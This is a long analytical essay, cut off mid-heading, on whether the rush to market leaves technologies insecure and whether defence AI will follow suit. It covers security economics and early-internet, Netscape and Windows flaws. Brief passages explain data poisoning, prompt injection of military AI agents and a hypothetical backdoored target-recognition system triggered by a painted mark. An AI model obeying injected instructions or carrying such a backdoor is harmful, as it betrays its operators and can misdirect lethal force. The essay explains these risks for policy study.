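# Why the rush to market has left new technologies insecure, and whether defence AI will repeat the pattern

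## The claim and its terms

In May 2020 Jan Kallberg, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, warned that artificial intelligence for defence might repeat the pattern of several civilian technologies that reached the market before anyone had made them secure. His article, *For ethical artificial intelligence, security is pivotal*, was an opinion piece on C4ISRNET, a news site about military technology, and gave his own view, not the Army's. He named three precedents: the early commercial internet, the remote control of factories and of plant such as pumps and power lines (through systems known as SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition), and the rapid growth of smartphone apps. In each case, he wrote, the priority was to get the product out, and "security was not the first thing on the developer's mind".

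Kallberg spent one paragraph on this history and gave no data for it. His main subject was the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and he used the history as a premise in arguing that all five depend on security. A policy of traceable decisions, for example, means little once somebody has tampered with the system that helps to make them. He does not oppose speed itself. CEPA's *Jan Kallberg*, his author page at the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists another article in which he complains that American defence innovation is slower than innovation in medicine or information technology.

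### The claim as a causal chain

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. A buyer with a great deal of money signals what it wants. Kallberg put the growth of the world AI market at 30 to 60 percent a year, with defence spending on AI projects rising faster still.
2. Firms race to supply it. They are under time-to-market pressure, meaning that they gain, commercially or politically, by releasing a product sooner and lose by releasing it later.
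3. Developers put security off, because it takes time and adds nothing that the customer can see.
4. The product spreads with its weaknesses inside it, and by then they are costly to undo.

Kallberg wrote mostly about the buying signal, the race and the neglect. An older column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, is plainer about how hard the damage is to undo. *Risks in Features vs. Assurance* argues that nobody can produce security by adding modules afterwards, and that engineers have to build it in from the start. An undated lecture slide on Columbia University's computer science site, *Time to Market Wins*, sums up the commercial logic as "reliability and security don't build market share". The slide grants that good development and testing lower a product's cost over its whole life. But each release adds so many features that it is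 in effect a new program, so no program lasts long enough for the savings to build up.

Any step in this chain could fail. Buyers can make clear that they want security and refuse products without it. Firms in a hurry can reuse components that others have already secured. And if protection turned out to be cheap to add later, delaying it would make business sense, especially where entering the market early brings a lasting gain in customers (a first-mover advantage).

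### What security means here

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines security as a combination of three attributes. Confidentiality means that nobody obtains information without authority. Integrity means that nobody alters the system or its data without authority. Availability means that the system is ready for authorised users. An American federal standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, also treats confidentiality and integrity as security objectives, and describes a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information.

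Avižienis and colleagues defined reliability as the continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A camera system that picks out tanks is unreliable if it loses them in fog, and unsafe if it guides a missile onto a lorry carrying its own side's soldiers. It is insecure if an enemy has tampered with the software so that it ignores any tank with a certain mark painted on the turret. It may still pass every trial in which nobody paints the mark. The last case differs from the other two because an opponent causes the failure. Ordinary testing can estimate how often non-malicious faults occur, but an attacker looks for an input that nobody tested.

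Kallberg treated reliability and security as one idea when he wrote on C4ISRNET that the principle "reliable" requires confidentiality, integrity and availability. This does no harm in a policy argument, but it matters for evidence, because a count of crashes or bug reports mainly measures reliability. A hurried product can have many bugs that no attacker can use, and a single flaw can be enough to let an attacker into a polished one.

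Two more definitions from Avižienis and colleagues help explain why markets handle security badly. A vulnerability is a fault inside a system that enables a fault from outside to do harm, and a fault stays dormant until something activates it. Until then, a product with the vulnerability behaves exactly like one without it, so customers cannot tell which to pay more for. Avižienis and colleagues also recognised that a system can fully meet its specification and still fail because the specification was inadequate. A product that is "insecure by design" is one such case, because its design never included a basic protection, such as a check on who is sending it a command.

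A retrofit is security added after a product has been designed, sale or installation included. How much work it takes depends on where the weakness lies. A coding error may need only a corrected version, but a check missing from the design may require changes to every device that exchanges commands with the product, including devices that other firms made and other people own. The column in Communications of the ACM made the same distinction. It traced a good number of the many flaws in the CERT/CC database, a catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, to basic architecture and judged that some of them are hard to fix by retrofit. The work also grows with the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. Kallberg expected AI to enlarge that surface radically and added that operators who cannot inspect the AI's workings might take weeks to notice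 a compromised targeting system.

### How civilian habits reach weapons

Kallberg's comparison of smartphone apps to weapons depends on the military's use of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, which it buys from the civilian market and changes little or not at all. He listed sensors, chipsets, electric controls and storage devices. These cost a fraction of the military equivalent and shorten development, so buying them saves money but also speeds up the race.

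The policy behind this dates from 1994, when William Perry, then secretary of defense, told the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) to stop dictating how suppliers should build things. His memorandum, the department's *specs and standards*, required performance specifications for both new systems and commercial items. A performance specification describes what a product must do and leaves the method to the maker. Two years later the Pentagon was working through more than 30,000 military-only contract specifications and expected to save close to $1 billion a year, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). Perry argued that "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector" and that commercial industry was advancing every week without the military. The drawback for security is that a performance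 specification protects the buyer against attack only if it requires resistance to attack.

Parts, working methods and people all move between civilian and military technology. The American legal definition of "dual use" that the Potomac Institute quotes covers processes and acquisition practices as well as products. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded Petcube, which sold about a million smartphone-controlled cameras for watching pets and throwing them treats. He turned to drones after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and his firms now build image recognition into weapons, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U attack drones found a small Nvidia computer inside, as Amy McAuliffe wrote in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

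Both articles show that civilian electronics readily and often end up in weapons, but neither reports a security flaw in these drones, so they are not enough to support Kallberg's argument. A part that millions of civilians use may also have had more scrutiny than one a contractor made in a run of two hundred, so buying commercial parts could raise security as well as lower it.

### What "defence AI" covers

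The term takes in at least four kinds of system, and an attacker would approach each of them differently.

Target recognition is the most familiar example. Azhnyuk's Lupynis drone carries a neural network that its makers trained on hours of combat footage. In the test that NPR watched, a pilot flew the drone, picked a car and let go of the control stick. The onboard computer then steered the drone to the car, which it can do over the last 500 metres of a flight. Systems that learn from examples are vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples so that the system later misbehaves.

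Autonomous vehicles may also choose the target themselves. McAuliffe described the V2U as a drone with the technical systems to do this, and noted that variants from late 2025 no longer carried the communications equipment that would suggest an operator. Removing the radio link leaves one less thing to jam, but it also appears to leave nobody able to call the drone back.

Decision support leaves the choice to people and shapes what they see. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, from the software firm Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Each of these sources is part of the attack surface. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven then outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and proposes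 a weapon for each target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran began.

Defence AI also includes chatbots and agents for staff. An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of steps by itself. The Pentagon planned its GenAI.mil platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. These are close to COTS in the plainest sense, and the Pentagon's announcement advertised a "familiar commercial experience". Agents also have a role in operations. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon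 Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, described a programme whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting. Software that reads text from many places is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the system follows them instead of its user's.

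Most public evidence on defence AI is American. The war in Ukraine is a partial exception, and it also shows that time-to-market pressure means something different to an army than to a software firm. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Ukraine refused to let AI make decisions in defence while Russia used it in attack, "we've lost". He may be right, and Kallberg's chain could still hold, because haste can be worth it even if it makes a system less secure.

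### Explanations other than haste

A new technology can be insecure for reasons that have nothing to do with a deadline.

A technology may be insecure because its designers trusted its users, rather than because they rushed. A network that links a few hundred colleagues needs few safeguards, and its designers could spend ten years on it and still leave them out. If trust is the cause, the same gaps should appear in systems that researchers built without time pressure, before there was a market to compete for.

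Or the designers may not have known about the attacks. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, developers and their managers seriously lacked understanding, and university courses taught too little security. Bibi van den Berg, professor of cybersecurity governance at Leiden University, disagrees, at least about the field as a whole. She and a colleague set out to read everything ever written on building security in from the start. She told a conference in The Hague, as Techzine reported, that by the early 1970s computer scientists had stated the principles of keeping software simple and giving users access only to what they need. Both accounts could be true if the knowledge stayed in universities and never reached the programmers. The programmers would still have been ignorant, but a firm with more time might have remedied that.

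A third possibility is that old equipment has been put to a new use. A controller that was adequate behind a locked door becomes a security risk once somebody connects it to a network because, as the ACM columnists put it, the environment has changed and the old protections may not address the new risks. The controller's design was not rushed, but the decision to connect it may have been, so the evidence has to include a separate date for each.

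Buyers' unwillingness to pay for security is harder to distinguish from haste as a cause of insecure products. According to the same column, customers ask for features, and a vendor who holds one back on security grounds loses the sale to a vendor who does not. Most customers never ask for an evaluation against the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security. Software contracts leave the customer with all the liability. Part of the harm also falls on people outside the sale, such as those attacked through a hijacked computer, which economists call an externality. In such a market, a firm with no deadline would still leave security out. If firms given extra time spend it on more features, then the deadline was not what kept them from adding security.

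Finally, governments have sometimes preferred weak security. During the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, which gave firms that wanted to sell a single version worldwide a reason to use weak encryption everywhere.

Insecurity can also have several causes at once. Van den Berg named three: the race to market, the money vendors make from selling add-on protection, and the complexity of a connected world. She drew these from the literature and did not measure how much each contributes.

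### What would count as evidence

If the claim is true, rushed products should be less secure than comparable products whose makers were not in a hurry. Comparable products do the same job for the same sort of buyer in the same years, and face equally determined attackers. The last condition is hard to meet, because a firm that wins a market by being early also attracts more attackers and more researchers. They will find more security flaws in its product even if the product has no more flaws than a rival's.

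Kallberg's three cases cannot provide this comparison, because he picked them as examples of rushed technologies with poor security. Suppose firms rushed 80 of 100 new technologies and developed the other 20 slowly, and half of each group turned out insecure. Haste would then make no difference. Yet 40 of the 50 insecure technologies would be rushed ones, and three drawn at random from the 50 would all be rushed about half the time. To learn anything about haste, one also has to look at the 40 rushed technologies that were secure and the 10 slow ones that were insecure, which a list of cautionary tales leaves out.

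The cases can still show the order of events inside a firm or a committee, which a statistical comparison does poorly. If the people in charge knew of a protection, could have used it and dropped it to meet a date, that is direct evidence for haste in that case. If the subject never came up, trust or ignorance is the more likely cause. If it came up and the customer declined to pay for the protection, the deadline doesn't explain the omission.

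## Economic models of shipping first and fixing later

Economists have several explanations of why it can make sense for a firm to leave a product insecure even when it knows how to secure it, and only some of them involve a race. The best-known account is Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. Anderson was a computer scientist at Cambridge who borrowed most of his tools from economists.

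### Why it pays to be early

Anderson began with three features of markets for information technology. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it, as with telephones (economists call this a network effect). The first copy of a program may cost millions to make and later copies almost nothing, so firms that compete on price alone drive the price towards zero and never recover what they spent. Customers who want to leave face switching costs, such as retraining staff and converting files. Anderson cited a result from network economics that a firm's customer base is worth the total cost of its customers switching. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to switch to a rival, the base is worth $200 million.

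All three features favour large firms, and together they tend to leave one firm with most of the market. Anderson's example was the personal computer. Once software developers came to believe that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first. That gave buyers a reason to choose the PC, which gave developers another reason to write for it. A small early lead in such a market can grow into a very large one, so Anderson thought the approach of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which cynics had attributed to Bill Gates's character, was perfectly rational in many markets.

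Anderson explained why firms in a hurry leave out security in particular by looking at platforms, products such as Windows that other firms build on. A platform vendor must attract those other firms, and security makes their work harder because a program that needs permission for everything it touches takes longer to write. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had controls on what each program could do, but most applications ran with an administrator's powers and so bypassed them. Looking back a decade later in *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) attributed Windows' insecurity to Microsoft's need to attract developers as it competed with the Mac and OS/2, rather than to careless engineers.

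The platform argument differs a bit from the claim that haste causes insecurity, because a vendor with a spare year and finished access controls would still have a reason to leave them switched off until it dominated the market. In *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, Anderson and Moore expected vendors to start with minimal protection and add security once they dominated the market, often of a kind that ties customers in more tightly. One can at least check this sequence against dates, but Anderson himself supported it with examples rather than data, and he acknowledged that economists dispute parts of the theory of network effects.

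### Buyers who cannot see security

A firm might resist releasing a product early if customers paid more for a secure one. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" model to explain why they often don't. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars never sell, even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

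Software buyers, like used-car buyers, have trouble telling good products from bad, since a product with a dormant vulnerability behaves just like one without it. Anderson and Moore thought that security can be "even worse than a lemons market", because often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either. A used-car dealer with a good car could offer a guarantee, but a software firm that doesn't know how many flaws remain in its product would have to guess what a guarantee might cost.

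Independent inspectors, the obvious remedy, have incentives too. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, and Anderson argued that this leads vendors to shop around for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory, though this is a small and probably unrepresentative sample. There is better evidence for websites, from a study by Benjamin Edelman that Anderson and Moore reported. About 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with some 8 percent of those carrying one large vendor's seal of approval, because dubious firms had more use for the seal.

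### Who pays for a breach

Even customers who can judge a product's security will buy too little of it if other people suffer the consequences. In an example Anderson took from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might gladly spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect the machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. The harm to those companies is an externality, so neither the owner nor the owner's software supplier has much reason to prevent it.

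Liability can move such costs back to the party able to prevent them. Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Although American banks bore the burden of proof, they spent less on security than the European banks and suffered much less fraud.

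This puzzled Anderson for years, until Varian suggested that it was a case of moral hazard, in which people who are shielded from a loss take less care to prevent it. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless, which eventually led to an epidemic of fraud. The banks then spent heavily, but not very effectively. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other differences between their banks, and Anderson and Moore wrote only that moral hazard "may have been" the cause. Still, security differed between firms doing the same job, and the explanation does not involve a race to market.

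Software vendors have passed most of the risk from their flaws to their customers, an arrangement that Anderson and Moore considered far from the best for society. One remedy would be to make vendors pay for the harm those flaws cause, but they doubted that a firm like Microsoft could buy insurance against such liability. Insurers rely on claims arriving one at a time, and a single flaw in Windows could produce claims from everywhere at once.

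### Why a monopolist may release too late

*Sell First Fix Later*, a 2003 paper by the economists Arora, Caulkins and Telang, challenges the assumption made so far that early release hurts everyone except the firm. In its formal model, a software firm decides when to release its product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. If the firm waits, it can remove more bugs before release, but it enters the market later. The two decisions reinforce each other, because investing in patching makes it easier for the firm to release early.

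The size of the market matters because a patch is a fixed cost. Suppose a fix costs $1 million to write. That is $100 a copy if the firm sells ten thousand copies, and ten cents a copy if it sells ten million. A carmaker that has to replace a faulty part pays for every car, so a larger market does not lower the cost of repair per car. In the model, market size therefore has no effect on the quality of physical goods, while a software firm in a larger market releases earlier and with more bugs. The 2006 version in Management Science, also titled *Sell First, Fix Later*, compared two monopolists with similar costs. The software seller released a buggier product than the seller of physical goods and invested more in support afterwards.

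All this fits Kallberg's account well, but the welfare result does not. In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price up by selling fewer copies, so it spreads the cost of patching over a smaller market than it could. In the 2003 version, which adds a competitor, the firm with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Its customers still get more value, because they can use the product sooner and the firm spends more on patching it.

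So a race to market can make products buggier and still leave people better off. To establish that firms *neglected* security, a critic has to show both that they shipped early with known or likely flaws and that the harm outweighed the benefit of having the product sooner.

It is less clear how far this applies to security, because the model is about bugs in general. A crash mostly hurts the person using the program, while a vulnerability can hurt people who never bought the product. Any such harm that the welfare sum omits would count in favour of waiting. The benefit of early release also depends on prompt fixes. In a later model by Arora, Telang and Hao (2008), vendors typically release patches more slowly than is best for society, so society could get the early release without the prompt patches that were supposed to justify it. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*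 (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) suggests that competition affects how quickly vendors release patches.

The assumption that fixing things later is cheap has some empirical support. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that problems take more effort to resolve in later phases of a project, contrary to a very common belief among programmers. But the study measured the effort of developers who still had the code in front of them. It is weak evidence about retrofitting ten thousand pumps in the field, where writing the new code may take less effort than the rest of the job.

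Another benefit of early release is that customers find bugs for free. August and Niculescu (2013) built this into a model of release dates in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*. In their model, the rate at which bugs are found depends on how many remain and how many people are looking, and customers can outpace the firm's own testers once enough of them send in error reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Customer reporting probably improves reliability more than security, because an intruder who copies a file without crashing anything generates no crash report.

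Welfare results of this kind also depend on the model's assumptions. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a monopolist that develops one top-quality digital product and can then make degraded versions of it at no cost. This monopolist invests too little in the top quality, whereas the one in *Sell First, Fix Later* releases a product with too few bugs. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the first model is about the range of qualities on offer and the second is about when to release, but neither establishes a general law about software firms.

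### A worked example

An invented example shows how the race and liability interact. Suppose a market is worth 100 to the firm that wins it. A firm that releases early wins with probability 0.7. A firm that first does security work, at a cost of 5, releases late and wins with probability 0.3. A breach has probability 0.5 after an early release and 0.1 after a late one, whether or not the firm wins the market. The breach does harm H, and the firm bears a share s of it, where s = 0 means that other people bear everything and s = 1 means full liability. The firm can then expect:

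- from early release, 70 − 0.5sH
- from late release, 30 − 5 − 0.1sH

Early release pays when the gain from it exceeds the added expected harm that the firm bears, or 45 > 0.4sH, where H is the harm and s is the firm's share of it. If H is 80, the right-hand side is at most 32, so rushing pays even for a firm that bears all the harm (it can expect 30 from early release and 17 from late). Such a firm does better to wait only when H exceeds 112.5. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm will rush until H reaches 450, and a firm that bears none of it will always rush.

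Full liability isn't enough because most of what a firm gains by rushing is business that a rival would otherwise have won. Being early adds 40 to the firm's expected winnings, but its rivals lose the same amount. For everyone taken together, rushing saves 5 in security work and adds 0.4H in expected harm, so waiting is better when H exceeds 12.5. When H is between 12.5 and 112.5, a fully liable firm rushes even though society would be better off if it waited.

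That calculation leaves out the value of having the product sooner, which is central to the model by Arora and colleagues. With H at 80, rushing adds 32 in expected harm and saves 5. If earlier use is worth more than 27 to customers, early release is better for society, even counting the harm from breaches.

Now shrink the first-mover advantage and leave everything else as it was:

| Chance of winning, early / late | Fully liable firm waits if H exceeds | Firm bearing a quarter of the harm waits if H exceeds |
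|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 112.5 | 450 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 62.5 | 250 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 37.5 | 150 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

When H is 80, a fully liable firm rushes in the first row and waits in the other three. In the bottom row there is no reward for being early, and the fully liable firm waits exactly when society would want it to. But a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm still skips the security work in that row unless H exceeds 50, because skipping it saves 5.

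In practice, changes in liability rarely come alone, so their effects are hard to predict from a formula. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models a vendor that runs software on its own machines for customers to use over the internet, and so bears more of the cost of defects than if it had sold them copies. In the model, this vendor releases earlier than a traditional one, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them, yet still earns more. The inequality above implies that it should be more cautious. Selling a service changes the whole business as well as the vendor's share of the harm, so the result does not refute the case for liability, but one can't assume that a firm will slow down just because it bears more of the cost of its defects.

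### One attacker against a well-funded defender

Another of Anderson's arguments concerns flawed products already in use. He imagined a man working for the Irish Republican Army who wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which Anderson supposed to have 1,000,000 bugs, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing.

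With a million bugs in the software, testing finds one about every thousand hours. The attacker has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year, so he finds one bug a year. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year. He finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is also 1 percent. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which appears to be a slip, since his own inputs give the lower figures. The correction strengthens his case. After ten years the attacker has about ten bugs, and the chance that the defender knows any given one of them is still only about 10 percent.

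The defender loses despite having ten thousand times the attacker's resources, because the attacker can use any bug the defender has not found.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of bugs matter for security, the attacker needs a hundred volunteers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. A single improvement to programmers' tools might remove a whole class of bugs. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson expected platform vendors to avoid this because it would make work harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

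His bug count looks high, which matters because the time an attacker needs depends on it. A million bugs in the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 is about 29 per thousand lines. August and Niculescu reproduced figures for organisations at five levels of a standard scale that rates how disciplined their development process is. Those at the lowest level averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines and those at the highest 1.05. At the highest level, a program the size of Windows 2000 would have about 37,000 defects. If 1 percent of them mattered for security, an attacker would need some 2.7 million hours to find one, far more than someone with a day job could spend. At the lowest level it would take about 380,000 hours. Careful development therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about seven. If haste is what keeps firms from developing carefully, this is a measure of how much it helps attackers,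 but the figures can't show whether haste is the reason.

Anderson also assumed that bugs are independent, so that one person finding a bug doesn't make anyone else more likely to find it. Andy Ozment, then his student, tested this against bug reports and found that different people do tend to rediscover the same vulnerabilities, which helps the defender. Ozment and Stuart Schechter also found that the rate at which people reported new vulnerabilities in the unchanged core of OpenBSD, a free operating system, fell over several years. Anderson later summarised this by saying that software was "more like wine than milk", because it improved with age. But this code had not changed, and a firm that keeps adding features to win customers also keeps adding new bugs.

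### When the models predict neglect

These models predict that firms will neglect security when an early lead lasts, when buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, when most of the harm falls on others, or when the firm expects to patch cheaply later. Any one of these conditions can cause some neglect, and only the first is about a race. The conditions vary greatly between markets, and they may not all hold for a military buyer that can inspect what it buys and whose own soldiers suffer if a product fails.

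The theory does not show how strong each of these forces was in any actual case. Different numbers in the worked example could make rushing look wise or foolish, and the same is true, less visibly, of the published models. The models also assume that the firm weighs the risk of attack and makes a choice. Anderson and Moore believed that this was broadly right. In their view, programmers had better tools and training than ten years before and could have written more secure software, but the economics of the industry gave them little incentive to. The columnists in Communications of the ACM instead blamed a lack of understanding. A model in which the firm compares a breach probability of 0.5 with one of 0.1 cannot describe a firm that never considered the risk. The weak access controls in Windows 95 fit Anderson's account of courting developers, but they fit equally well with the possibility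 that nobody at Microsoft expected attacks on home computers.

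## The early commercial internet in documents and worm data

Documents from the time can help show whether the people who built a product had attacks in mind. For the internet, these include design papers, mailing lists, company memos and patch notices, the oldest of which were written before there was a commercial market.

### A network without competitors

David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s, listed the goals of its design in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). By then DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been working on the protocols for about fifteen years. The main goal was to connect existing networks to one another. Clark gave seven more, in order of importance:

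1. Communication continues when networks, or the gateways between them, fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Somebody can account for the resources that people use.

The order reflected a military purpose. Clark explained that in wartime people care more about keeping a network running than about who used how much of it, and that designers of a mainly commercial network would have put accounting near the top. Security is not on the list. When Clark annotated the paper in 2013, he found this odd. He had not hinted, even in his passage about surviving failures, that somebody might cause them on purpose, and he could no longer reconstruct what the designers had been thinking. Around 2008 he had drawn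 up a new list for a future internet and put security first.

The pioneers have since given several reasons. Steve Crocker, who worked on the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, told SC Magazine (2019) that so few people were on the project that it wasn't hard to track down anyone who abused the system. Clark told the magazine that he and his colleagues had thought about security a lot, but that encryption came in separate, expensive boxes and everyone would have had to agree on an algorithm. Vint Cerf, who helped invent the internet's main protocol, doubted that a network burdened with encryption would have attracted enough users.

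Crocker also said, "There's no question we traded speed-to-market for security." Of the people in these documents, he comes closest to admitting haste. But he was speaking some fifty years later about a project that had no customers or rivals. He thought security would have made the network harder to use and kept it from spreading so quickly.

One early warning came in the late 1970s from Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI International. Lynch met a colonel who was keen for the military to use email, and put him off the idea by showing him how easy it was to forge a message.

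A bigger warning came on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a 99-line program that copied itself from machine to machine. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, call it the first malicious worm (a program that spreads without anyone opening a file), although Morris contended he had meant to highlight security flaws. It got in through weak passwords and known holes in Unix programs for email, remote access and looking up other users. Machines infected several times became too slow to use. The worm reached perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet, according to an estimate one poster repeated years later in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list.

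The worm's attack on the look-up program used a method that recurs later in this history. A program sets aside a fixed space in memory, called a buffer, for incoming text, say 500 characters. If the program doesn't check the text's length, an attacker can send 600 characters, and the last 100 overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. By choosing the text carefully, the attacker can make the computer run his own instructions. The program Morris attacked this way came from the University of California, Berkeley, which was not competing to get a product to market.

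### Netscape's guessable keys

The rush to market began with the web. By 1995 companies wanted to take orders online, and customers had to send them credit card numbers. Netscape, which made the most popular browser, had developed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protocol to encrypt this traffic. It gave the browser away, and SSL spread with it. Somebody broke the first version of SSL within ten minutes of its unveiling, according to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications*, a 1996 essay.

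The better-documented failure was in the browser rather than the SSL protocol. SSL encrypts each connection with a secret key, which is a large random number. Computers cannot produce random numbers by calculation, so a program takes a starting value, called the seed, and scrambles it. Anyone who can guess the seed can repeat the scrambling and get the key.

On 29 August 1995, in *Netscape's RNG* (1995), Ian Goldberg told a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts that he had begun to trace how Netscape's browser produced its keys. Netscape would not release the details, so Goldberg and David Wagner, both PhD students at Berkeley, reconstructed them from the finished program. In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, they reported that on Unix machines the seed for these keys depended only on the time of day and two numbers assigned by the operating system, one to the browser and one to the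 program that started it.

An attacker with an account on the same machine could look up both numbers with a standard command and learn the time to the second with ordinary tools for recording network traffic. He then had to guess only the microsecond, and an ordinary workstation could try all one million possibilities in about 25 seconds. An attacker without an account faced at most 47 unknown bits, or about 140 trillion possibilities, but tricks for guessing the two numbers cut the work to minutes. By comparison, the 128-bit keys advertised for the American version of the browser have about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

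Two students, Goldberg and Wagner, found the flaw without the source code, so an expert review before release would probably have caught it. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security told them that he had offered Netscape such a review and that Netscape had declined. The fix required no new science, since Colin Plumb had explained how to generate unpredictable numbers in a programmers' magazine in November 1994. Jeff Weinstein, who later took over Netscape's security library, admitted that he had not thought to examine the code that made the seed. May's *Re: netscape's response* (1995), a reply on the same mailing list, quotes his admission.

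The race to market may not explain all of this. Bidzos did not say why Netscape turned him down, and Goldberg and Wagner complained of the company's secrecy rather than its schedule. A firm can refuse outside reviewers because it has no time for them or because it doesn't want them to see its code.

American export rules also weakened Netscape's browser by limiting the international version to 40-bit keys. Nearly all Netscape browsers in use were that version. Several people had already recovered data encrypted with 40-bit keys by trying every key, in as little as 30 hours, using spare time on many machines. Another year of development would not have fixed this weakness, because the law would still have required short keys.

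Netscape repaired the flaw quickly. Four weeks after Goldberg's first post, Taher ElGamal of Netscape asked outside experts, in *Random seed* (1995), to help make sure the company got the fix right. Netscape soon released a corrected browser. It also published the source code of the patch, though not of its other security code, and in 1996 it replaced the protocol itself with version 3.0. A firm that expects to patch cheaply would hope for roughly this situation, in which the flaw is in one company's program and users can download a new copy for free.

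### Microsoft's errors and Microsoft's defaults

Economists attribute the weak access controls of Windows 95 to Microsoft's efforts to attract developers. *Trustworthy Computing ten years on* (2012), an insider's recollection, supports the simpler possibility that the company did not expect the attacks. By this account, Microsoft had not planned for home computers on a worldwide network before December 1995, and Windows 95 had gone on sale that August. One man's memory is weak evidence about a large company, but if he is right, Microsoft designed Windows 95 for standalone computers, and the danger arose when people connected them to the network.

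Microsoft sold Windows 2000 Server for use on networks. In June 2001 the security firm eEye found an unchecked buffer in it, the same kind of error that the Morris worm had exploited thirteen years earlier. Microsoft (2001) acknowledged that anyone who could open a web connection to the server could take complete control of it. The faulty component checked whether the sender had permission to run its administrative commands, but only after the buffer overrun had happened.

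The bulletin also shows that many machines were needlessly exposed. Windows 2000 Server installed a web server by default, and the faulty component with it, even if nobody used the search feature the component was for. Customers of the older Windows NT 4.0 were safe unless they had added the web server from a separate package. Microsoft's security checklists recommended switching off the component's connection to the web, but Windows switched it back on whenever an administrator added or removed another part of the system.

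Haste may explain the error, since a slower review could have found the missing check. But it is a poor explanation for including an optional component in the standard installation, because leaving one out takes hardly any programming time. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* reported Microsoft's usual defence, that there is a trade-off between very tight security and ease of use. A server that works as soon as it is installed is easier to sell, however long the programmers have to write it.

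The database program SQL Server 2000 let customers run several copies on one machine, and a new service told other computers how to reach each copy. The functions behind this service contained two unchecked buffers, according to Microsoft (2002). Earlier versions had neither the service nor the flaws. Microsoft had also put a version of the database engine inside other products, such as its programming tools, so some owners may not have realised they had it.

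### Two worms, measured

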